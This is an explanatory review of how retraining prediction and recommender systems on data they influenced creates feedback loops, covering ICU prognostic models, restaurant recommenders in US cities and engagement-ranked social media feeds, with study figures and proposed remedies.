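Retraining a model on patients whose care it influenced can entrench the harm. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Trained on records from 2015 to 2020, the model forecasts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose forecast is below 10 per cent, so such patients go without it and die. After retraining on their records, the model forecasts a zero per cent chance. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out, because none of these patients would receive it.

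Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10 per cent of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation assumed that the patient received palliative care and died. It then updated the model on the altered records. The model started with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, so it wrongly marked a fifth of survivors as likely to die. When doctors always trusted it, this rate climbed with repeated updates. The AUC of a simple linear model nevertheless stayed stable, because the updates moved the boundary between predicted death and survival without much changing how the model ranked patients by risk.

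Without the feedback loop, a model that engineers kept updating did better than one trained once on the 1996 and 1997 records, but with the loop, the old model did better. Refitting on only the latest year of data, which earlier researchers had recommended for keeping up with change, was among the worst options. The false positive rate grew more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and its assumption that every trusted false alarm ends in death is severe.

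Real cases are hard to study because once doctors act on a forecast, they can't observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, they may withdraw life support from a patient who is comatose after a cardiac arrest because test results look bad, and then nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that such predictions obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome.

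The 2026 German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* reduced this problem by following 101 comatose patients whose doctors had not withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. After a year, about a third had avoided a poor outcome. Single warning signs from bedside and laboratory tests produced some false alarms, but two or more signs together produced none within 14 days. The sample was small, and doctors may have continued life support for patients who seemed to have better prospects. The study evaluated conventional tests, not learned models, but a model trained on ordinary records would have the same gap in its evidence.

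### Warnings that erase their own evidence

The opposite loop makes a useful model appear inaccurate, as with Krueger and colleagues' collision alerts, whose successes look like errors in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, so that doctors can give fluids and hydrocortisone. When treatment prevents the low blood pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate as treatment improves.

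Retraining on such records can switch the warnings off and on again. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 per cent of patients with certain signs die under ordinary care and 20 per cent die with extra care, and that the model issues a warning when predicted risk exceeds 30 per cent. The first model predicts 40 per cent and issues a warning, staff provide extra care, and 20 per cent die. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 20 per cent and issues no warning, so deaths return to 40 per cent. The next retraining restores the warning and the cycle repeats. No forecast can match the death rate it produces, because any forecast above 30 per cent leads to 20 per cent mortality and any other forecast leads to 40 per cent. Grunberg and Modigliani's guarantee that some forecast will come true does not apply here, because outcomes jump at the treatment threshold.

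In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this loop as part of a project that used 130,000 patient records from New York and Boston. They split the intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and applied it to the next. They changed a chosen share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warnings had saved those patients, then retrained the model and repeated the process. After each update they reset the threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths, so a worse model would produce more false alarms instead of missing more deaths.

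Even when warnings saved only 5 per cent of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, one retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The proportion of survivors wrongly flagged rose from 56 to 73 per cent. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so they would probably have issued fewer warnings at the same threshold. These runs also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients correctly rated as safe died of neglect, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that specificity, the proportion of survivors correctly left unflagged, fell by 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining.

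A model that helps patients can also distort the training data for another model. Acute kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps prevent it also prevents some deaths. The training data for a later mortality model then include patients who had dangerous signs but survived. In the simulations, such a model had 8 to 15 per cent lower specificity. When two models ran at once, acting on one forecast changed the patient's condition and could make the other forecast obsolete, which reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

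### Evidence from hospitals

Recent hospital studies show that the conditions for these loops exist, but they rarely measure the loops themselves. A systematic review from August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, discusses two studies of sepsis warning systems. One found 18.7 per cent fewer hospital deaths among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. However, staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or when more staff are on shift, and both factors affect survival. The other study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced a model, and estimated a 17 per cent reduction after adjusting for patient mix and long-term trends. Neither study was randomised. If the estimates are roughly right, real alerts may prevent a larger share of deaths than the 5 per cent that was enough to damage Vaid and colleagues'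 simulated model.

SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland, can distort the data used to train its next version. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), which describes version 4, notes that general practitioners can already see version 3 scores and may act on them. If a doctor prevents an admission because of a version 3 score, the patient may look low-risk in the data used to train version 4.

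A fall in accuracy after deployment is hard to interpret. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026), a model that predicts death after surgery had a slightly lower AUC in live use than in development, and clinicians had acted on some of its predictions. But the live system also covered a different mix of patients, so the fall is not evidence of a loop.

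Even widely used products are still usually tested for accuracy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have installed. Across 227,091 hospital stays, the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it produced many alerts. Those results don't show whether the alerts saved anyone. If staff were acting on the alerts, a lower AUC at one hospital could mean that the model predicted sepsis less accurately there, or that better care prevented some of the cases it predicted.

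Tests on archived records can make retraining look safer than it is. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital and tested it on 455,496 later ones. Regular retraining helped a little. But the model had played no part in those patients' care, so the test could not have revealed a feedback loop.

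### Remedies and their costs

The most direct test of a model is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly gives some doctors, wards or hospitals access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Such trials are expensive, can take years and are sometimes unethical. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) warns that the model may also be out of date by the end. For example, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016, so a sepsis trial under way at the time would have had to handle a change in the outcome it was measuring.

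A cheaper design, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above a treatment threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from their treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this design to models that keep changing. The design reveals little about patients far from the threshold.

Another remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would forecast 70 per cent survival for slow tumours with or without treatment. For fast tumours it would forecast 50 per cent with treatment and 30 per cent without, so doctors could see that only these patients benefit. To build such a model, researchers need either large trials with detailed patient data, or ordinary records and the assumption that they have measured everything that influenced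 both treatment and outcome. The cancer centre could not have built one from its own records, because it had never left a patient untreated.

Hospitals can also keep some patients' outcomes free of the model's influence. Fybish and Susnjak mention withholding model-recommended treatment from a subset of patients to gather data, though those patients may lose a useful treatment. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) write that pausing a whole programme has similar risks and could mean furloughing its staff. If a randomised trial of the treatment already exists, its control group provides an unbiased test of the model. Their method reweights the treated patients so that the test can include them too. The test measures how well the model predicts risk without treatment, but it doesn't show whether using the model helps.

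Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record when a forecast influenced care, not only whether the model was switched on. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between whether a recommendation factored into the decision, how the clinician responded and whether the patient received the intended treatment. Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had systems that could track a forecast's influence on care.

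Good records alone would not make retraining safe. Vaid and colleagues tested two corrections, and neither fully restored performance. Removing the affected patients left fewer deaths to learn from, and adding a marker for them led the retrained models to rely on it too heavily. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false records, because all the false records were among the flagged patients. The ACP Internist summary, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), therefore includes advice to simulate a model's updating strategy at each hospital before using it there.

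American and European regulators recommend monitoring medical models after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the regulators' guidance focuses on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to report how a model's forecasts and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

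## Restaurant recommenders retrained on the visits they caused

A recommender system picks a few items out of thousands to show each person. Maps, review sites and food apps use these systems to suggest places to eat. The systems usually learn from records of what people did, such as visits or purchases. A system uses these records to score each item for each person, then shows each person the items with the highest scores.

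Visit records reflect both what people like and what the app showed them. A restaurant may have few visits because people dislike it or because the app rarely suggested it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A recommender that treats every visit as a sign of taste will keep recommending the restaurants it already shows.

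Chance alone can start the loop, even if no restaurant's food changes. Suppose that each of many small restaurants gets an average of two visits from app users every four months, with the number varying at random (in a Poisson distribution). If the model is trained only once, each restaurant keeps averaging two visits. About 14 per cent get none in any four-month period, but most of those recover in the next. If engineers instead retrain the model after each period, so that a restaurant's expected visits equal the number it has just received, a restaurant that gets none in one period gets none in any later period. After one period 14 per cent of the restaurants have stopped getting visits from app users, after two periods 28 per cent, and after nine periods, or three years, 69 per cent. The average number of visits across all the restaurants stays the same.

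### Simulating three years of meals

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, simulated such a loop in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used anonymised GPS records from October 2016 to March 2017 and selected 4,000 residents in each metropolitan area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from four income groups. The records contain no incomes, so they grouped residents by the median income of their home neighbourhood.

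The simulated residents keep the dates and durations of their real trips, and only the places where they eat change. For each food trip, the program draws a search radius from the distances residents actually travelled to places new to them. The algorithm then lists the 20 highest-scoring venues within that radius of the resident's last stop. The resident goes to one of these venues and is more likely to choose one with a higher score. Each venue has a weekly capacity of one and a half times the visits these residents actually made to it in the corresponding week. Once a venue is full, the algorithm stops suggesting it until the next week. Simulations of song or film recommenders don't need these distance and capacity limits, because any number of people can choose the same song or film from anywhere.

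At the end of each simulated week, the program retrains the algorithm on the previous four months of visits, including those the algorithm caused. The six-month schedules repeat until about three years have passed. In the out-of-loop control, the program trains each algorithm only once, on real visits. Everything else stays the same, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of retraining.

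Weng and colleagues compared four main algorithms:

- UR-POI ranks the venues a person has already visited by how often that person went.
- ItemKNN favours venues similar to those the person has visited, and treats two venues as similar when the same people go to both.
- UserKNN ranks venues by how often the people with the most similar histories went there.
- Markov uses everyone's movements, ranking venues by where people usually go next from the same neighbourhood and type of food venue.

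### Measuring segregation and lost visits

The study's segregation index describes how unevenly the people who share a person's venues divide among the four income groups. Let τ_qα be the share of all time at venue α that people from income group q spend there, and let τ_iα be the share of person i's time that goes to venue α. Person i's exposure to group q, and the index itself, are

τ_iq = Σ_α τ_iα τ_qα and S_i = (2/3) Σ_q |τ_iq − 1/4|

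The index is 0 when exposure to the four groups is even and 1 when a person shares venues with only one group. Suppose the four groups account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time at one café, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent at another. Someone who goes only to the first café scores (2/3)(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15), or 0.27. Someone who divides their time equally between the two cafés scores 0. The index counts everybody who uses a venue, whether or not they are there at the same time. They include between 65,525 and 290,977 other people per area, whose real visits the simulation leaves unchanged.

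The second measure, venue disappearance, is the share of venues that no simulated resident has visited in the past three months. It covers only the food venues that these residents visited during the first four months of real data. An unvisited venue may still be open and have other customers, because the simulated residents are only a sample of the city. Weng and colleagues do not report how many venues the same residents actually left unvisited over three months, so the control is the main baseline.

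### What retraining changed

Over the last six months of the simulations with retraining, 21 to 71 per cent of venues went unvisited, depending on the algorithm and the area. In the control, the range was 5 to 30 per cent. For UR-POI in Boston, 45.8 per cent of venues went unvisited with retraining and 15.1 per cent in the control, so retraining accounts for 67 per cent of the unvisited venues. Across all areas and algorithms, this share ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. In Boston, the losses levelled off within weeks in the control but kept growing over the three years with retraining. The invented restaurants above show the same pattern.

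| Boston | Offline accuracy | Segregation index | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Real visits | – | 0.291 | – | – |

The segregation figures in the table come from the runs with retraining. UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm, left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they were in their real visits, and retraining caused about three-quarters of that increase. Residents of the poorest neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, and in Boston their segregation index rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

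UserKNN and Markov reduced segregation by sending people from different income groups to the same places. Residents' choices of venue overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as in reality, which left fewer visits for other venues. UserKNN left the most venues unvisited in all four areas. But a recommender can reduce segregation without leaving so many venues unvisited. LightGCN, a neural network that Weng and colleagues tested only in Boston, matched UserKNN on segregation but left 17.8 per cent of venues unvisited.

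Distance and capacity limits don't explain these results. When simulated residents in Boston chose at random among the same reachable venues, only 3 per cent of venues went unvisited and the segregation index fell to 0.163.

The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. Each standard deviation increase in a neighbourhood's activity (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with 48 per cent lower odds that a venue there was unvisited. Poorer neighbourhoods also lost more venues, but this association was much weaker, with 8 per cent lower odds for each standard deviation increase in income.

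### Why the accuracy test favours segregation

Platforms commonly choose an algorithm with an offline test, which scores it on past data that its outputs could not have affected. Here, each algorithm had to predict where people really ate in the last two months of the GPS records. The score, NDCG@20, is highest when the venue a person chose is first in the list, half as high when the venue is third, and zero when it is outside the top 20.

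UR-POI does well on this test because people often return to familiar places. In the real data they also try new ones, but UR-POI can suggest only venues a person has already visited. If the person doesn't go to a venue for four months, it leaves the training data and UR-POI stops suggesting it to them. For a resident who always follows the suggestions, the set of venues can therefore shrink but never grow. The offline test cannot detect this because it scores a single set of predictions against visits the algorithm did not influence.

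In every simulation, the more accurate of the four main algorithms produced more segregation, and LightGCN fits the pattern too. But this is a small set of algorithms, and the main four differ chiefly in how much they rely on a person's own history. A model that was accurate because it predicted which new places people would like might not increase segregation. The most useful comparison for a platform is between UR-POI and ItemKNN, because Markov is too inaccurate to be a realistic alternative. A platform that looked only at accuracy would choose UR-POI, even though ItemKNN scores only 4 to 5 per cent lower, keeps segregation close to its real level and leaves far fewer venues unvisited.

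### Promoting less popular venues

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. Their method, tail-boost, gives each venue α a new score:

s′_α = (1 − λ)ŝ_α + λû_α, where u_α = 1/log(2 + n_α)

s_α is the algorithm's own score and n_α is the number of residents who visited the venue in the previous four months, so u_α is larger for less popular venues. The program rescales the quantities with hats to run from 0 to 1 among the venues under consideration. The setting λ controls the strength of the boost.

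Suppose a busy restaurant has ŝ = 1 and û = 0, while a little-known one has ŝ = 0.3 and û = 1. With λ = 0.35, the busy restaurant scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.545. With λ = 0.5, the little-known one scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.5.

For each algorithm in Boston, Weng and colleagues picked the strongest tested boost that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15 per cent.

| Algorithm | λ | Accuracy lost | Change in unvisited venues | Change in segregation |
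|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.55 | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 0.35 | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 0.45 | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
| Markov | 0.35 | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

Tail-boost reduced venue loss by 54 to 75 per cent, but it reduced segregation less. Under UR-POI, people were still 13 per cent more segregated than in reality, down from 21 per cent. Each row comes from a single simulation, although five repeated runs at other strengths also showed large reductions in venue loss.

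People tend to avoid restaurants where their own income group is a small minority, so a remedy that sent them to such places might fail. Weng and colleagues therefore measured the share of each person's venues where people from the same income group accounted for at least half of the time spent by other visitors. This share fell by 7.9 per cent under ItemKNN and rose under the other three algorithms.

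xQuAD did little to reduce the number of unvisited venues. It tries to match the share of less popular venues in a person's recommendations to their share of that person's past visits. In tests with ItemKNN and UserKNN, its effect on unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7 per cent fall to a 0.9 per cent rise. If one in ten of someone's past visits was to a less popular venue, a matched list of 20 contains about two such venues, so the recommendations preserve the existing imbalance. Tail-boost instead promotes little-visited venues to everyone, regardless of their history.

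History-based remedies may work better on denser data. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) retrained recommenders over 50 simulated rounds. They found that xQuAD had a lasting effect on a dense set of film ratings, though only at high strengths, and that its effect was often weak on sparser data from Epinions, a review site. Restaurant visits are also sparse, which may partly explain xQuAD's poor results in Boston.

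Tail-boost would fail an offline test because the accuracy score falls when the method ranks a little-known restaurant above the one where someone actually ate. The benefit comes later, when people follow the new suggestions and their visits keep the restaurant in the training data. Past records contain no such visits, so the test can't measure this benefit.

### How far the results apply to real cities

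In the main simulations, residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, which no real population does. When Weng and colleagues simulated Boston residents who followed recommendations on 25 to 75 per cent of trips, the algorithms ranked in the same order on segregation, but fewer venues went unvisited. The range of 21 to 71 per cent is therefore better read as the result of total reliance on recommendations than as a forecast.

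Repeating six months of schedules for three years also means that nobody moves house or changes jobs, no restaurants open, and people's tastes don't respond to what they eat. The recommender learns about venues only from recent visits, so one that drops out cannot return. A real app may also have reviews, menus and paid listings, and a real resident may notice a restaurant while walking past. These omissions probably exaggerate how permanent the losses are.

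The capacity rule also disadvantages small restaurants. If none of the sampled residents visited a venue in a real week, its capacity in the matching simulated week is zero. But few venues went unvisited in the random-choice simulation, which used the same rule, so the rule cannot be the main cause.

Apart from LightGCN, the study's algorithms are classic methods, some decades old, and commercial systems are more complex. The study also omits chatbots, which many people now ask where to eat. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) audited restaurant recommendations from five language models across 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. Weng and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that chatbots already give venues uneven exposure, but an audit from one point in time doesn't show whether a feedback loop makes the imbalance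 grow.

Only the platforms can observe the whole loop directly. Mauro and Pappalardo (2025) knew of no experiment by outside researchers that had yet measured its effects. In *The Urban Impact of AI*, they also note that the European Union published rules in July 2025 on how approved researchers can obtain platform data.

### Homogenisation in an earlier simulation

Chaney and colleagues had already separated the effect of retraining from that of training once. They simulated 100 users, who each chose one item at every step while new items kept arriving. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps. In the other, they first trained it after 10 steps and then retrained it at every step.

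Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation, the tendency of users to make the same choices, with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. Two people with ten choices each and five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one that had access to every user's true preferences.

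After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. The users who became most like their nearest neighbours generally benefited least. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, independently replicated the study with 400 trials per recommender and also found much more homogenisation with repeated training.

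Chaney and colleagues invented the preferences of their simulated users, so they could measure whether those users were better off. Weng and colleagues based their simulation on real movements, but they cannot tell whether a resident enjoyed the meal. Weng and colleagues also found that a loop can do harm without making people more alike. UR-POI confined residents to their own habits, while UserKNN sent different residents to the same places.

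Chaney and colleagues also warn that when an earlier recommender influenced the data used in an offline test, the test favours new recommenders that resemble it. This bias may affect tests on the GPS data, since people in 2016 could already look for restaurants on Yelp and Google Maps.

### What field experiments found

A recommender can increase the variety of each person's choices while reducing variety across the population. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each person consumes twice as many items, but no one consumes C or D.

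Several simulations produced this pattern. Mauro and Pappalardo used check-ins at restaurants and other venues in New York and Tokyo. They found that recommendations spread each person's visits more evenly across venues, but that some algorithms concentrated citywide visits in fewer places. ItemKNN was the exception and slightly reduced this concentration, which fits its low venue loss in the later study.

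Holtz and colleagues found the reverse in a field experiment on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast saw one of two lists of ten podcasts. One list was based on each person's music history, and the other showed the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The personalised list increased podcast plays by 28.9 per cent. Among people who played any, the categories each person heard were 11.5 per cent less diverse, while differences between listeners grew by 6 per cent. Plays also spread more evenly across podcasts.

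The experiment tested something different from the simulations, so it doesn't refute them. Its comparison group saw a list of popular podcasts, so almost any personalised list would have spread listening more widely. The recommendations also stayed fixed for the two weeks, without retraining, which makes the experiment more like Weng and colleagues' control than their main simulation. Most of the effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended.

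Whether recommendations appear to increase or reduce variety also depends on how users are compared. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations often consumed a wider variety of items than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers followed users with a fixed level of reliance, each user's variety fell over time under every algorithm. The decline was similar at all levels of reliance, so much of it may come from how the simulated users choose for themselves.

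Evidence from Netflix also counts against the idea that recommenders always make popular titles more popular. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied an experiment with 8.5 million users. Better recommenders moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. The most obscure titles, the nearest equivalent to the simulation's unvisited restaurants, gained almost nothing. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's system with one based on popularity would reduce engagement and the diversity of viewing. Both studies compare better recommenders with worse ones and do not isolate the effect of retraining. Netflix employed most of the researchers on both.

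## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Recommender systems also choose and order the posts people see on social media. In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were optimising for easily measured numbers such as clicks and time spent. They wrote that this produced "extremely addictive" software with side effects that included harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. They estimated the loss at a million years of healthy life every year, assuming that people spent roughly 100 million person-years annually on these platforms and lost 1 per cent of their well-being during that time. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", although they thought their main argument still held. Audits and randomised experiments now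 allow better tests of parts of the claim.

### How engagement ranking works

Engagement means recorded user reactions such as clicks, replies, likes and viewing time. When someone opens a feed, the platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. A model then estimates how likely the person is to react to each post in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

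score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The company running a feed chooses how heavily to weight each predicted reaction. X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, but a 3 per cent chance of liking a politician's insult and a 2 per cent chance of replying. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for any reply, friendly or angry, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and the insult scores 0.03 + 0.54 = 0.57, so the insult ranks higher.

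Twitter ran A/B tests that randomly assigned users to either a ranked feed or a chronological one. Milli and colleagues report that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking succeeded by the company's own measure.

A ranked feed can change its own inputs in three ways. Users' reactions become labels in the model's training data, so an angry reply to one post may lead the feed to show more posts like it. Users may also follow accounts that the feed showed them, which adds those accounts' later posts to the posts it can rank. People who post can see which posts get reactions and may write more posts like those, which changes what is available to everyone.

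### What Twitter's ranking selected

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might reflect their own choices. To measure the ranking's effect, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these posts in random order.

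The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random ranked post would express more anger than a random chronological one about 63 per cent of the time and more hostility about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 70 per cent. Reading the ranked posts made people angrier and, to a smaller extent, happier. It also made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

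Participants also said, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it. They slightly preferred the ranked posts overall (by 0.06), but they preferred the political posts in the chronological list to those the ranking chose (by 0.18). The extra time people spend on a ranked feed is therefore poor evidence that they want the political posts it shows them.

Readers might misjudge an author's mood or hostility, so Milli and colleagues repeated those ratings with GPT-4, a language model, and got similar results. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

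The audit captured only one moment, so it can't show a loop developing. Earlier rankings may also have shaped its chronological baseline by influencing whom the participants followed and what those accounts had learned to post. If so, the audit understates the total effect of ranking. However, the changes in how participants felt about their opponents may have faded quickly.

### Ranking by what users say they want

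Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement ranking.

But the new list also gave readers less contact with the other side. Partisan posts became rarer almost entirely because posts from the reader's opponents disappeared. Hostility fell because fewer posts attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new list did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

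A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. With only three possible scores, many posts tie, and the original method broke ties at random. When the researchers favoured less hostile posts in a tie, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more posts from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than twenty posts to choose from, and might find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to see.

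Platforms record engagement automatically but rarely know what users would say about a post. Stated preferences can also conflict with enjoyment. In an experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose content that matched what they actually wanted than what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that tracks only current engagement could miss these effects.

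*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reorders a person's feed according to values the person chooses. The tool might have the same drawback as the stated-preference ranking. Ziv Epstein, who worked on the tool, warns in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes. A test on the social network Bluesky used a different ranking, which its designers call "diversified extremity". Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that people using this ranking or a chronological feed saw less contentious content than people using an engagement ranking, and still had a positive experience.

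### Angry replies as training data

Epstein and colleagues suggest how a feed could drift from what its users care about. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person. For each participant, they then calculated the rank correlation between how common the values were in those posts and how strongly the person held them, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

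Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

Replies are the proposed cause. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, which suggests that many replies were arguments. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who likes posts they agree with and replies to argue with other posts could therefore see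 more and more posts they disagree with.

The study directly measured the correlation between the promoted posts and users' values, and X's heavy weighting of replies is public. The evidence about replies is more limited. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, so if the 6.8 per cent refers to these reactions, the sample contained about 65 replies. The study also did not observe people's replies changing their later feeds, the step that would close the loop. Epstein and colleagues say this needs a causal test. A platform could run one by ignoring some users' replies when ranking posts for them, then comparing their feeds with everyone else's.

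The partisan gap may have another explanation. The posts that attracted the most engagement across X fitted Republicans' values better, so an algorithm that promoted popular posts to everyone could produce the gap without learning from an individual's replies. Epstein told Gault that X might contain more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

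X has reportedly changed its algorithm since then. *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Engadget, reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said recommendations of enraging content had fallen by an order of magnitude. X had not formally responded.

### How the feed changes whom people follow

The best evidence for any of the three loops comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's default algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on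 as well as off.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each effect compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
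| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

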